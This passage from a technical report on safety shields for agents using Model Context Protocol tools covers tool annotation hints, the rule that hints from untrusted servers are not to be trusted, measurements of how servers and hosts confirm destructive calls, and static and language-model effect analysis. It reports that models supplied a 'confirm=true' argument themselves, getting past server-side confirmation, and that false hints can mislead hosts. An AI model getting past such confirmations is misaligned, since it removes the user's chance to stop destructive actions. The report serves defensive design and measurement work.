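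That figure doesn't carry over to the full set of tools, because half the sample comes from flagged pairs, while DCIChecker flagged only 11.20% of the tools it checked. Each unflagged pair in the sample represents about 76 tools and each flagged pair fewer than 10, so the five misses should count for much more. Applying the error rates to the 1,907 flagged and 15,123 unflagged tools gives:

> Correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
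>
> Missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
>
> Recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

This assumes that the 200 pairs in each group are a random sample of all the tools with that verdict, and that the human labels are correct. Shi and colleagues describe the selection as random. The miss rate is based on only five misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, and recall could be anywhere from roughly 68% to 94%. The central estimate raises the share of inconsistent tools from 11.20% to about 13% of those with a description.

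The same correction affects the comparison with other checkers. MCPDiff, the closest earlier method, found 90 of the 197 inconsistent pairs. But the sample includes few of the pairs that DCIChecker misses, so MCPDiff's count excludes most of any that it could find among them. DCIChecker's lead is probably large enough to remain after the correction, but it would be smaller.

A shield builder might prefer the reverse question alone. It flagged all 197 inconsistent pairs, so the arbitration step must have overruled it on the five that DCIChecker missed. It also flagged 53 of the 203 consistent pairs. With the same reweighting, it would flag somewhat more than a third of all tools, and most of those flags would be false. If the builder responds to a flag by adding may-effects, false flags only make the shield stricter. The direct question alone would be a poor choice because it flagged only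 47.21% of the inconsistent pairs.

Even a correct verdict of "consistent" gives a shield less information than it needs. The arbitration prompt instructs the model to disregard trivial discrepancies, but a discrepancy that is trivial for choosing a tool may matter to a policy. DCIChecker also doesn't read the code of outside libraries, which received 43.3% of the calls made at the depth limit, and it can't examine what a remote service does with a request.

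## Self-declared hints in the Model Context Protocol

Someone has to interpret a developer's prose before a shield can use it. The Model Context Protocol also gives developers four yes-or-no fields, called hints, for describing a tool's effects in a form that a program can read directly. The hints are part of the optional annotations in a tool's definition and are mostly meant to help a host decide whether to ask the user to confirm a call. The protocol's March 2025 revision introduced them, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nothing in the revision of 28 July 2026 that affects them.

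### The four hints and their defaults

The definitions below follow *v2026_07_28*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's official Python development kit. A program generates the page from the schema for the protocol's July revision.

| Hint | Default | Meaning of "true" | Meaning of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool does not modify its environment | No claim |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may make destructive updates to its environment | The tool makes only additive updates |
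| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | No claim |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool's domain of interaction is closed |

The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. For `openWorldHint`, the schema gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as a closed one.

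A host that follows the defaults must assume that a tool without annotations may change and destroy things, have further effects when called again, and contact outside systems. The specification's definition of `get_weather` has no annotations, so the host must assume all this even of a weather lookup.

The host also has to fill in the defaults itself. In the Python kit, a missing hint has the value `None`, which Python treats as false in a condition. Code that only tests whether `destructive_hint` is true would therefore treat every unannotated tool as non-destructive, the opposite of what the schema prescribes. The same mistake with `open_world_hint` would cause the host to treat every unannotated tool as closed.

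### What each hint removes from the model

If the builder of a shield knows nothing about a tool, Next has to contain every abstract state, because the tool might do anything. The default values of the four hints don't shorten this list, but each hint has another value that does if the builder believes it.

Setting `readOnlyHint` to true removes every transition in which the call changes the tool's environment. The schema doesn't define "environment", but the term can't include the result that the host adds to the conversation, because otherwise no tool that returns anything could be read-only. A read-only tool may therefore bring private data into the session. It may also send data off the machine, as a read-only web search does with its query.

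Setting `destructiveHint` to false removes the transitions in which the call deletes or overwrites something and keeps those in which it adds something. This helps with a policy that no file may be lost, but not with a policy about disclosure, because sending a message is an additive change.

A true `idempotentHint` rules out transitions in which repeating a call with the same arguments has a further effect. Suppose a policy allows at most one payment, and the connection breaks before the result of a payment call arrives. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, the client has to resend the lost request as a new one. If the hint is true, the user pays at most once; otherwise, the user may pay twice. The shield can use the hint only if it remembers earlier calls and their arguments. The five-tool abstraction doesn't, because it treats all calls to a tool as one action. The hint's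 definition also doesn't specify what happens if another tool changes the environment between the two calls.

Setting `openWorldHint` to false removes from the model the transitions in which the call exchanges data with anything external. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that "external" might mean outside a corporate network or beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. If a memory tool runs on another company's computer, its developer could still regard its domain as closed, but every call would send its arguments to that company. A builder whose policy is that nothing leaves the user's system has to know where the server runs before using this hint.

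All four hints can only remove may-effects. A developer can't use them to declare a must-effect or a precondition.

### The five tools with truthful hints

The five tools from the earlier example could truthfully have the following hints. A dash marks a hint that has no meaning because the tool is read-only.

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
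| `read_notes` | true | – | – | false |
| `get_weather` | true | – | – | true |
| `post_message` | false | false | false | true |
| `clear_session` | false | true | true | false |
| `queue_digest` | false | false | false | true |

A closed-world label would also be defensible for `queue_digest`, because the tool only adds an entry to a queue and the system does the sending later. The results below are the same either way.

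If the builder has only these hints and treats everything they leave open as possible, the shield allows only 2 of the 15 pairs of state and tool: `read_notes` in "clean" and in "private". It blocks `get_weather` and `post_message` in every state because they may contact the outside and no hint rules out that they read private data first. For example, a tool that looked up each of the user's private contacts on a public website could truthfully have the same hints as `get_weather`. The shield blocks `clear_session` because a tool that isn't read-only might bring in private data and queue a digest. In "queued", any tool might bring in private data, so the agent has no allowed call and the state is no longer in the winning region.

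Most of this loss occurs because no hint covers private data. The maintainers quote a commenter on Simon Willison's newsletter who suggested fields such as `reads_private_data` and `can_exfiltrate`. If every tool also had truthful values for these two fields, and `can_exfiltrate` covered sending data later, the shield would allow 11 of the 15 pairs. With the full declarations it allowed 12. The two fields would block the additional pair, `get_weather` in "private", because a weather request sends something out.

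Even then, the agent would be much worse off than the count suggests, because no hint can express that one tool undoes another's effect. The destructive hint on `clear_session` means only that the tool may delete something. So unless the host checks the conversation itself, an agent that has read a single note could never post a message again.

The hints also don't identify the resource that a tool accesses. If a file tool isn't read-only, the builder can't tell whether it changes the user's photos or only its own log, so a shield that protects one directory would have to block the tool completely.

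Finally, each hint has one value for all calls to a tool, whatever their arguments. `execute_sql` can read a row or delete a table, so its developer can't truthfully mark it as read-only or purely additive, and the shield must treat every query as a possible deletion. The server can't solve this by changing its tool list as the session develops, because the July revision of the Model Context Protocol forbids a list that varies as a side effect of other requests.

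### The dispute over trust

The protocol doesn't prevent a server's developer from setting `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the schema, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

The rule settled a dispute from when the hints were only a proposal. According to the maintainers' account, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the `title`, which is only a display name. The compromise was to call everything a hint and require clients to distrust hints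 by default. A client with reason to trust a particular server may still rely on its hints.

The maintainers defend using imperfect hints in programs that enforce policies, as long as the program also cross-references other signals. This is reasonable for a program that only has to decide when to ask the user, but less convincing for a shield. A shield needs the hint only when the other signals don't establish that a tool changes nothing, and in that case its proof depends on the hint.

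Hints from a trusted server can still be wrong, so a builder who relies on them depends on the developer's care as well as their honesty. An honest developer may misunderstand a hint or forget to update it when the code changes, as Shi and colleagues found with descriptions.

### Why the cautious defaults depend on the trust rule

The defaults are the worst case for every effect that the hints cover, so a shield that always applied them could not miss one of those effects. But a host might apply the defaults only where hints are missing and trust the rest. A malicious developer could then avoid the defaults by supplying false hints.

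In terms of the soundness condition, believing a hint can only shorten the list of possible outcomes:

> Next with believed hints ⊆ Next with the defaults

The longer list always includes the real outcomes, provided the builder has also allowed for effects the hints don't cover, such as reading private data. The shorter list is certain to include them only if the hints are true, so the shield has to use the longer list for an untrusted server, whatever hint values the server supplies.

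A single untrue hint can do a lot of damage because `destructiveHint` only has meaning when `readOnlyHint` is false. A host that accepts a `readOnlyHint` of true will ignore `destructiveHint`, even if the server has set it to true. A host that relied on untrusted hints would also be stricter with an honest developer who left them out than with a dishonest one who filled them in.

For a shield that starts from the defaults, the compromise amounts to Hosmer's position. Cautious values from an untrusted server add nothing to the defaults, and the shield must not relax the defaults in response to permissive ones, so it behaves the same if it ignores both.

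Untrusted hints can still be useful to a builder who has already departed from the defaults because of other evidence. If the builder removed a may-effect because the documentation describes the tool as read-only, but the server sets `destructiveHint` to true and leaves `readOnlyHint` false, the builder has good reason to restore it. This is safe even if the hint is wrong, because the shield would only block more than it needs to. The schema's advice, taken literally, rules out this use too.

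### Hint or contract

In March 2026 the maintainers published five tentative questions for judging proposed annotations. One is whether the proposal is for a hint, which informs decisions, or a contract, which enforces them. They argue that if an annotation's value depends on its being true, the proposal is really for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

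A shield's proof depends on its declarations being true, so by the maintainers' own test, the shield shouldn't rely on hints for a guarantee. The maintainers make the same point about data theft and recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs to be sure that a tool can't send data out.

The test seems too strict for the hints that already exist. The maintainers describe skipping confirmation for a read-only tool as a typical use of `readOnlyHint`, which makes sense only if the hint is true. Under another of the five questions, they say the hint isn't actionable when it comes from an untrusted server. A shield builder can likewise use hints from a server they have independent reasons to trust, but the guarantee then depends on those hints being correct.

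The proposal might instead use `_meta`, a field that accepts keys of the developer's choosing. The maintainers consider this reasonable when one organisation runs both the server and the client. That organisation could publish complete declarations there, including must-effects, preconditions and resource names, and have its own shield read them. Ordinary hosts would ignore the unfamiliar key, so this doesn't help a builder who combines servers from many developers.

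### Proposals for new annotations

Changes to the protocol go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). In March 2026, the maintainers listed five SEPs on annotations or closely related capabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which established the Tool Annotations Interest Group on 20 April, has a different and explicitly incomplete list.

| Proposal | Status in March | Status in the charter |
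|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Draft | Draft |
| SEP-1984, Comprehensive Tool Annotations | Draft | Draft |
| SEP-1561, `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
| SEP-1560, `secretHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
| SEP-1487, `trustedHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
| SEP-1862, Tool Resolution (preflight checks) | Not listed | Draft |
| SEP-2417, Model Preferences for Tools | Not listed | Draft |

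Developers at GitHub and OpenAI proposed SEP-1913 based on gaps they found while running MCP in production. Its main addition, according to a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is annotations on a tool's responses, with rules for how labels spread through a session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, and a yes-or-no label applies to the whole as soon as it applies to one part.

Both rules are conservative for a shield, since they never drop a may-effect that an earlier response introduced. But the rule that sensitivity never falls would make `clear_session` useless. Once the agent had read the notes, the session would count as private until it ended, even if the tool had removed every trace of the notes.

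Response annotations also arrive after the call has run. The shield can use them to work out which abstract state it is in now, for example whether a search of the user's email returned anything private, but it would still need a declaration on the tool itself to decide whether to allow the call. A preflight check happens before the call and could in principle take the arguments into account. It would apply only to that call, though, so the shield would still have to assume the worst case for later calls when it computes the winning region.

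The same post describes two other hints that would be easier to translate. `egressHint` would indicate that a tool can send data outside the system, whereas `openWorldHint` combines sending data with reading untrusted content. If the builder could trust a value of "false", they could remove every transition in which the tool sends data out. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. The builder would know that an undo exists but not which tool performs it, so the shield still couldn't plan how to reverse the action.

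In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 proposed a reference implementation of SEP-1913 for the Interest Group's repository. It would let a server declare how sensitive data is (health records or credentials, for example), where inputs and outputs go, and how severe outcomes are. Declared destinations would give a shield some of the information about resources that it now lacks.

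The July 2026 revision of the protocol included none of these proposals. The Interest Group can't adopt them because its charter limits it to recommendations and leaves binding changes to the SEP process. Its charter and repository contain no decision on the existing hints. The charter records no changes since April and still lists as open whether to add annotations on responses, annotations that change between calls, or further static hints. In June, the README of the group's repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), contained only a heading.

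The Model Context Protocol now also requires conformance tests before a standards proposal can become final. For a new hint, these tests would presumably check that clients and servers transmit and read the field correctly, but they could hardly check whether each server's developer had set it to the right value.

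## What deployed servers declare and how host applications use it

The four hints can help the builder of a shield only if developers set them, and the protocol doesn't require them to. Two studies from 2026 counted how many tools have hints, one for remote servers and the other for servers that users install on their own machines. Two more examined the source code of host applications to see whether anything stops a call before it reaches a server.

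### How many tools have hints

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It contained 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. They requested the tool list from each of these without logging in or calling any tool. Nearly half of the addresses failed to connect, but 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for 98,291 in total.

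Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints. However, a single publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without this publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%. The lower figure is a better guide to what developers do, since the publisher's 1,274 servers probably reflect a single decision.

Tools on local servers have hints less often. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 distributed through npm, a public repository of JavaScript software, and started each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 ran, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so a study of well-known servers would overstate how common hints are.

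Every server in Afsar's sample had hints on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). The figure of 58.8% is therefore less precise than 2,766 tools would suggest. One server has 300 tools, so its developer's choice alone moves the figure by about 11 percentage points. The share of servers without hints, 63%, is steadier, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 70%, but it still describes only the servers that started.

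### How many of the hints shorten the model

The number of hints overstates how much a shield can learn from them, because a hint that repeats the default doesn't rule out any outcomes. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 65.8% of tools have a `destructiveHint`, but most of these also have `readOnlyHint` set to true, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructive hint that applies.

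That hint is true for 3.1% of all tools, which is what a cautious host would have assumed anyway. It is false for another 9.8%, so a builder who trusts the server could remove deletions and overwriting from the model for those tools. Excluding the dominant publisher doesn't change the 3.1% or the 12.9% total much.

`readOnlyHint` has a much larger effect. Servers set it to true on at least 52.8% of the tools in the census, or 26.0% without the dominant publisher. A builder who believed every server would therefore model more than half of the tools as changing nothing in their environment. The census can't confirm that these tools change nothing, because it covers only what the servers declare.

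### Eight anomalies that the hints can't exclude

Trofimov and Novikov also examined what tools would need to provide for a multi-step task to end in a consistent state. In their example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros at the same time. Both tools work correctly and both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight.

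They describe eight such anomalies, most of which arise because an effect in the outside world can outlast the plan that led to it.

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A payment succeeds, but the reply is lost and the agent pays again | A way for the tool to recognise the repeated request |
| Missing effect | A payment fails without a reply, and the agent completes the order anyway | A reliable way to look up the outcome; joint completion when several tools are involved |
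| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it has paid | A check of the outcome before the refund |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip but still has a non-refundable ticket | A way to undo the purchase or hold it back |
| Premature externalization | A job offer goes out, and the manager then refuses approval | A preview or a provisional hold |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | A record of which effects depend on others, and control over when they become final |
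| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Coordinated access to the file |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see the offer and when |

The hints come closest to covering duplicated effects, because `idempotentHint` concerns repeated calls. But two identical payments may both be intentional, so a payment tool needs an identifier for each intended payment to recognise a retry. A server cannot use any of the hints to declare that a tool accepts such an identifier or which argument contains it.

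The hints offer even less for the other seven. No hint indicates whether the host can look up an outcome, preview a change, hold it back or undo it. Preventing conflicts requires information about pairs of operations on the same resource, but each hint describes a single tool. `openWorldHint` can indicate that a tool reaches outside parties, but not when they will see an effect. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the hints can't fully express any of the required capabilities. A developer can still provide some of these capabilities through a tool's arguments or description, but the builder then has to learn about them tool by tool.

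Lost replies are a problem for a shield too, because its proof assumes that the current abstract state is known. If the reply to a payment call never arrives, the payment may or may not have happened. Trofimov and Novikov argue that without a reliable way to learn the outcome, every way of finishing the task is risky. Retrying may pay twice, continuing may leave the order unpaid, a refund may return money that nobody paid, and giving up may leave a payment in place. They leave a formal proof of this claim to future work. A shield could keep both possible states in its model and block any call that would be unsafe in either, but this might block every call that would finish the task.

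The catalogue also leaves out false declarations, such as when a developer calls a tool reversible and it isn't. A richer set of hints would therefore let a builder rule out these anomalies only if developers filled it in correctly.

### What servers do before a destructive call

Even coarse hints could help a host decide when to ask the user. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the two points at which a person can stop a call. The host can prompt the user before forwarding the call. The server can also use elicitation, a question that the host relays to the user, if the host supports it.

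The sample consisted of 1,000 of the 17,554 public code repositories from the official registry, made up of the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random from the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the sample. It flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained a verb such as "delete". Two language models from different developers then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of these tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

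Yao and colleagues sorted the destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings. The shares below are estimates for all destructive tools in the population they sampled.

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Runs the call without asking and doesn't set `destructiveHint` to true | 70% |
| T1 | Sets `destructiveHint` to true but doesn't ask | 20% |
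| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the call | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%) have no server-side confirmation. The T2 tools offer little more protection. In a live test with a harmless task, the model supplied the confirmation itself on all five hosts that let the call through.

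The labels appear to be reliable. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and chose the same tier for 58. They were sure whether the tool was destructive in 56 cases and disagreed with the models in five of these. Each time, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues also tested the models on edited copies of real servers and 30 artificial ones, for which they knew the right tier in advance, and the models made no mistakes.

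The rule-based program is the weaker part of the study. It flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in the 40 repositories where the two models listed every tool. Yao and colleagues added the missed tools to their estimate, so it depends heavily on those 40 repositories. The total stays between 87% and 91% when any single repository with missed tools is left out. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain. The interval for T0 runs from 43% to 88%, so it is hard to say how many destructive tools have a hint that identifies them as destructive.

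Few servers use elicitation, and most that do can proceed without the user's answer. In the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 130 of these tools can still run, usually after the model sets a confirmation argument. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

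### What hosts do before a destructive call

By default, most hosts run ordinary tool calls without an approval step. Yao and colleagues used an AI agent to trace the default path of such a call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents). They found no approval step in 32 hosts, made up of 16 applications and all 16 kits. Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls, and Qwen Code uses a language model to decide. A second agent from another vendor reached the same outcome for all 20 hosts it checked.

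Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, bases its decision to prompt the user on the hints. It prompts unless a tool's hints mark it as read-only and non-destructive, or as non-destructive and closed-world. Visual Studio Code uses the hints less, normally prompting for every tool except those marked as read-only.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool with a destructive hint, even if the tool also has a read-only hint. This rule is more cautious than the protocol's schema requires and is safe even with an untrusted server, but the exemption for read-only tools is safe only if the read-only hint is true. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to configuring Codex, describes approval settings for whole servers and individual tools, so a user who distrusts a server can require approval prompts for it.

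The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote in March 2026 that confirmation prompts are the most common use of hints. If they are right, hints have little influence on how hosts behave, since only two of the 41 hosts use them this way by default. The maintainers also reported that most clients take installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, and make no further distinctions.

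*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify the source code of 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub. In 37.2% of them, the code includes a step that holds a call until the user approves it. The share is similar among the 25 applications, nine of which have some kind of approval step by default. But Majeed and colleagues also counted applications where the step is off by default, so the share that prompts a new user is probably lower.

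They also found that 77.2% of the applications check a list of enabled servers or tools and can refuse a call on that basis. Only 20.0% have neither a list nor an approval step. These results come from static code, but when the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the labels were correct. This is encouraging for someone who wants to add a shield, because most hosts already have a place in their code where a program can refuse a call. However, the existing check needs only the tool's name, and the shield would still need declarations.

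### What a different default would change

To see how the two sides combine, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. They counted a pair as unapproved if the call would run without an approval step under the default settings. They then calculated the effect of three changes. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the user would be asked about a tool that the program had flagged but the models judged not to be destructive.

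| Default | Unapproved, 25 applications | Unapproved, all 41 hosts | Questions about non-destructive tools, 25 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 74.9% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the hints mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 0% | 32.5% |

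The observed figures depend on which hosts are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, whose behaviour they took from documentation, the share for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

Relaying elicitation would change little because so few servers use it. If servers refused whenever they got no answer, no call would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Some of these refusals would come after the user had approved the call in the host, because a server can't detect that approval.

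Prompting for every tool not marked safe is far more effective. A tool is marked safe if `readOnlyHint` is true or `destructiveHint` is false, so the host believes the hints that are present and applies the protocol's cautious defaults to missing ones. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that the server doesn't confirm and whose hints mark them as safe. This share is the same for applications and for all hosts because each host's own default no longer matters. Including the tools that the rule-based program failed to flag raises the share across all hosts to at least 10.6%. This is a lower bound because the calculation assumes that tools the program didn't find at all have no hints and would therefore trigger a prompt.

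Some of the remainder may come from truthful hints. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but the developer of a tool such as `post_message` can truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false. The host would then send the message without asking the user. Yao and colleagues point out that a host could instead prompt for every tool that isn't read-only, which would catch more of these calls but produce more prompts.

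Prompting already places a heavy burden on users. The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% covers tools that the program flagged because they looked dangerous, so it may overstate the burden for harmless tools. But every tool without hints would trigger a prompt, and 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample have none. Users who face so many prompts may stop reading them, and the study measures only whether a person has to decide, not whether they pay attention.

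### How often the hints are false

None of these studies compared hints with observed behaviour, so there is no good estimate of how often a tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true changes something when it runs. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and Afsar called none with side effects. Yao and colleagues read the servers' code without running it, and Majeed and colleagues studied only the applications. Shi and colleagues compared code with descriptions rather than with hints.

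The remainder of 5.4% to 10.6% is the closest available evidence, but it answers a different question. It concerns the share of destructive tools whose hints mark them as safe, while a builder needs to know what share of the tools marked as safe are destructive. Suppose that a fifth of all tools are destructive, which is about the proportion in the 40 repositories that the models listed in full, and that hints mark half of all tools as safe. If 10.6% of the destructive tools are among those marked as safe, then:

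> Destructive share of the tools marked as safe: (0.20 × 0.106) / 0.50 ≈ 4%

If the errors were independent, an agent with ten such tools would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one destructive tool. The builder would have to examine what the tools do to find out which, if any, are destructive.

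## Specifications inferred from code and execution records

A builder who doubts what developers declare about their tools can infer what the tools do from their code or from records of earlier calls. The code covers rare cases as well as common ones but isn't always available. Records may exist even for a tool whose code is secret, but they cover only what occurred in those calls.

### Following calls from the entry point

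Static effect analysis works out what a program may do by examining its code without running it. It starts at the tool's entry point, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and collects every operation that writes or sends something. If that function calls others, the analysis adds their effects too. For a function *f*:

> Effects(*f*) = Direct(*f*) ∪ Effects(*g*₁) ∪ … ∪ Effects(*g*ₙ)

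Direct(*f*) contains the writes and sends in *f*'s own code, and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are all the functions that *f* might call. Functions can call each other in a circle, so the analyser starts with empty sets and repeats the calculation until no set grows.

Suppose `get_weather` uses one helper to request the forecast and another to write the location to a log file if a debugging option is on. The analysis lists two may-effects, a network send and a file write. It lists the write even if the option is off, because it doesn't determine which branch a run will take. If the code chooses between several functions at run time, the analysis includes the effects of all of them. If the code builds a file name from an argument, the analysis may have to assume that the tool can write to any file. These assumptions are safe because they can only add may-effects.

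The analysis can also show what a tool leaves unchanged. If it has covered every operation and none of them touches the calendar, the builder can declare that the calendar stays the same. This part of a declaration is called the frame condition, and developers' descriptions rarely support it. Must-effects need a different calculation, because the builder has to show that the change happens on every path through the code. If `clear_session` returns early when a session is locked, removing the private data is only a may-effect unless the precondition excludes locked sessions.

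*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) is an analyser of this kind for agents written in Python. It finds each tool by the code pattern that registers it and treats everything reachable from there as part of the tool. It recognises effects using rules about how libraries behave, for example that `redis.set()` writes to a store that other components can read. It has fixed rules for common libraries and uses a language model once per codebase to add missing ones. ACaM then labels data as public, internal or secret, follows it through variables, files and shared memory, and fills in 19 properties for each tool, such as whether it reads a secret or starts another program.

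In an example from Santra and colleagues, `get_news` stores its access token in a dictionary that all tools share, and `sync_prefs` later sends the whole dictionary to a preferences server. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they send the token to a server that has no use for it. A shield can catch this only if its abstraction records whether the dictionary contains a secret. The builder can therefore also use the analysis to find out which facts the abstraction needs.

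### Where the analysis stops

Static analysis can follow a call as far as a network request, but it can't determine what the remote service does with the request. Santra and colleagues also exclude code that modifies itself after deployment and code that defeats analysis through obfuscation or reflection, where a program looks up its own functions while running. When ACaM can't resolve part of the code, it marks the result as unknown instead of safe, and the builder of a shield has to treat an unknown effect as one that may happen.

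A shield has to assume that a tool running entirely on someone else's machine could have any effect. Even if the developer publishes the source code, a user cannot easily check that the remote machine runs the published version.

Tools that run code supplied in an argument cause a similar problem. `execute_sql` passes a query to a database, so analysis of the tool's code can at best report that a call may do anything the database account allows. The builder can limit what a call can do by giving the account fewer permissions, which is more reliable than trying to predict the queries.

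A missed entry point is more dangerous than an unknown result, because it produces no warning. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), MCP servers register and dispatch their tools in many ways, and existing analysers recognise few of them. Snyk Code, a commercial analyser, mainly supports simple declarations such as those of FastMCP, a framework for writing servers. If an analyser misses a tool, its report lists no effects for that tool, and a builder might conclude that it has none. The builder can check for this by comparing the tools in the report with the list that the server sends to the host.

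Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) give an example of this risk in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. The static part of their program searches for suspicious text, such as `subprocess.run`, which starts another program, but doesn't follow calls. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, it detected risky capabilities in both Python servers but gave all seven JavaScript servers a risk score of zero, because it can't analyse JavaScript. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that text matching can also miss indirect or disguised calls.

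Some analysers leave effects out on purpose. When a tool builds a file path at run time, ACaM can't tell which file it will read, so it labels the contents as internal. Labelling them all as secret would be safer, but Santra and colleagues say this would produce too many false alarms, and they accept missing some secrets. That is sensible for a program that searches for vulnerabilities, but a shield's proof may depend on an effect that the default leaves out, so a builder has to check such defaults before treating the results as complete.

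To measure ACaM's accuracy, Santra and colleagues annotated 24 agents by hand, 10 of them real and 14 copies with planted data leaks. The static part alone had a precision of 0.947 (the share of reported answers that were correct) and a recall of 0.936 (the share of correct answers that were reported). These figures average over all possible answers, including "no" and "unknown", so they don't give the share of real effects that the analysis missed. Santra and colleagues say that ACaM misses capabilities more often without the language model, so the static part isn't a sound over-approximation.

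### Specifications written by language models

A language model can also read the code or documentation and write the specification. It can interpret prose and often knows what an unfamiliar library does. The specification may look convincing, but it can omit real effects as easily as it can include false ones. The builder therefore can't assume, as with a sound static analysis, that any error makes the shield stricter.

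On the same 24 agents, language models working alone had a precision of 0.831 and a recall of 0.853, so they produced both false positives and false negatives. These figures are generous because Santra and colleagues tried 12 combinations of model and prompt and counted only the best one for each agent, which a builder couldn't identify without the correct answers. In a second test, the models had to trace planted leaks through the code. They usually identified the secret and where it went, but failed to give the full chain of calls in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM.

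Prompts can be designed to push errors in the safe direction. Two of the six prompting strategies made the model defend or reconsider only its "no" answers, because Santra and colleagues regard a missed capability as the more serious error. No combination matched ACaM. In Yao and colleagues' comparison with human labels, the models erred only towards caution, but a different model or prompt might err the other way, so a proof can't assume that errors will be cautious.

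The complete version of ACaM combines the two methods. The static analysis settles what it can, and the language model fills in the rest but cannot change settled answers. This raised precision to 0.980 and recall to 0.991. In DCIChecker, by contrast, Shi and colleagues use a static step to collect the code and a language model to give the verdict.

For a shield, it matters whether the language model can only make the result stricter or can also loosen it. When ACaM first labels data, the model can raise a label from internal to secret but can't lower it, so its mistakes can only make labels too strict. When it fills in open properties, its output can be yes or no. In the news example, its output is that `get_news` doesn't leak the access token, because the tool sends the token to the news service only to log in. That answer is reasonable for Santra and colleagues, who are looking for leaks,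 but under a policy that no secret may leave the system, it would remove a real may-effect. A builder could avoid this by keeping the effects that either method finds and ignoring the model's "no" answers.

### Contract2Tool

*Contract2Tool* tests how well language models can write contracts from different amounts of evidence. Each contract lists what a tool requires, what it produces, a risk label and, optionally, a cost. The test uses 100 invented tools for calendars, email, documents and other areas, some of them near-duplicates or distractors. Each tool has a hand-written contract that serves as the correct answer.

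In the first version of the test, the models receive only the tool's name. Later versions add the description, then the schema, then short documentation. Other versions provide execution traces, which record the state before and after each call, alone or with the documentation. A program then translates the models' wording into a fixed vocabulary, so "event identifier" and similar phrases become the same variable.

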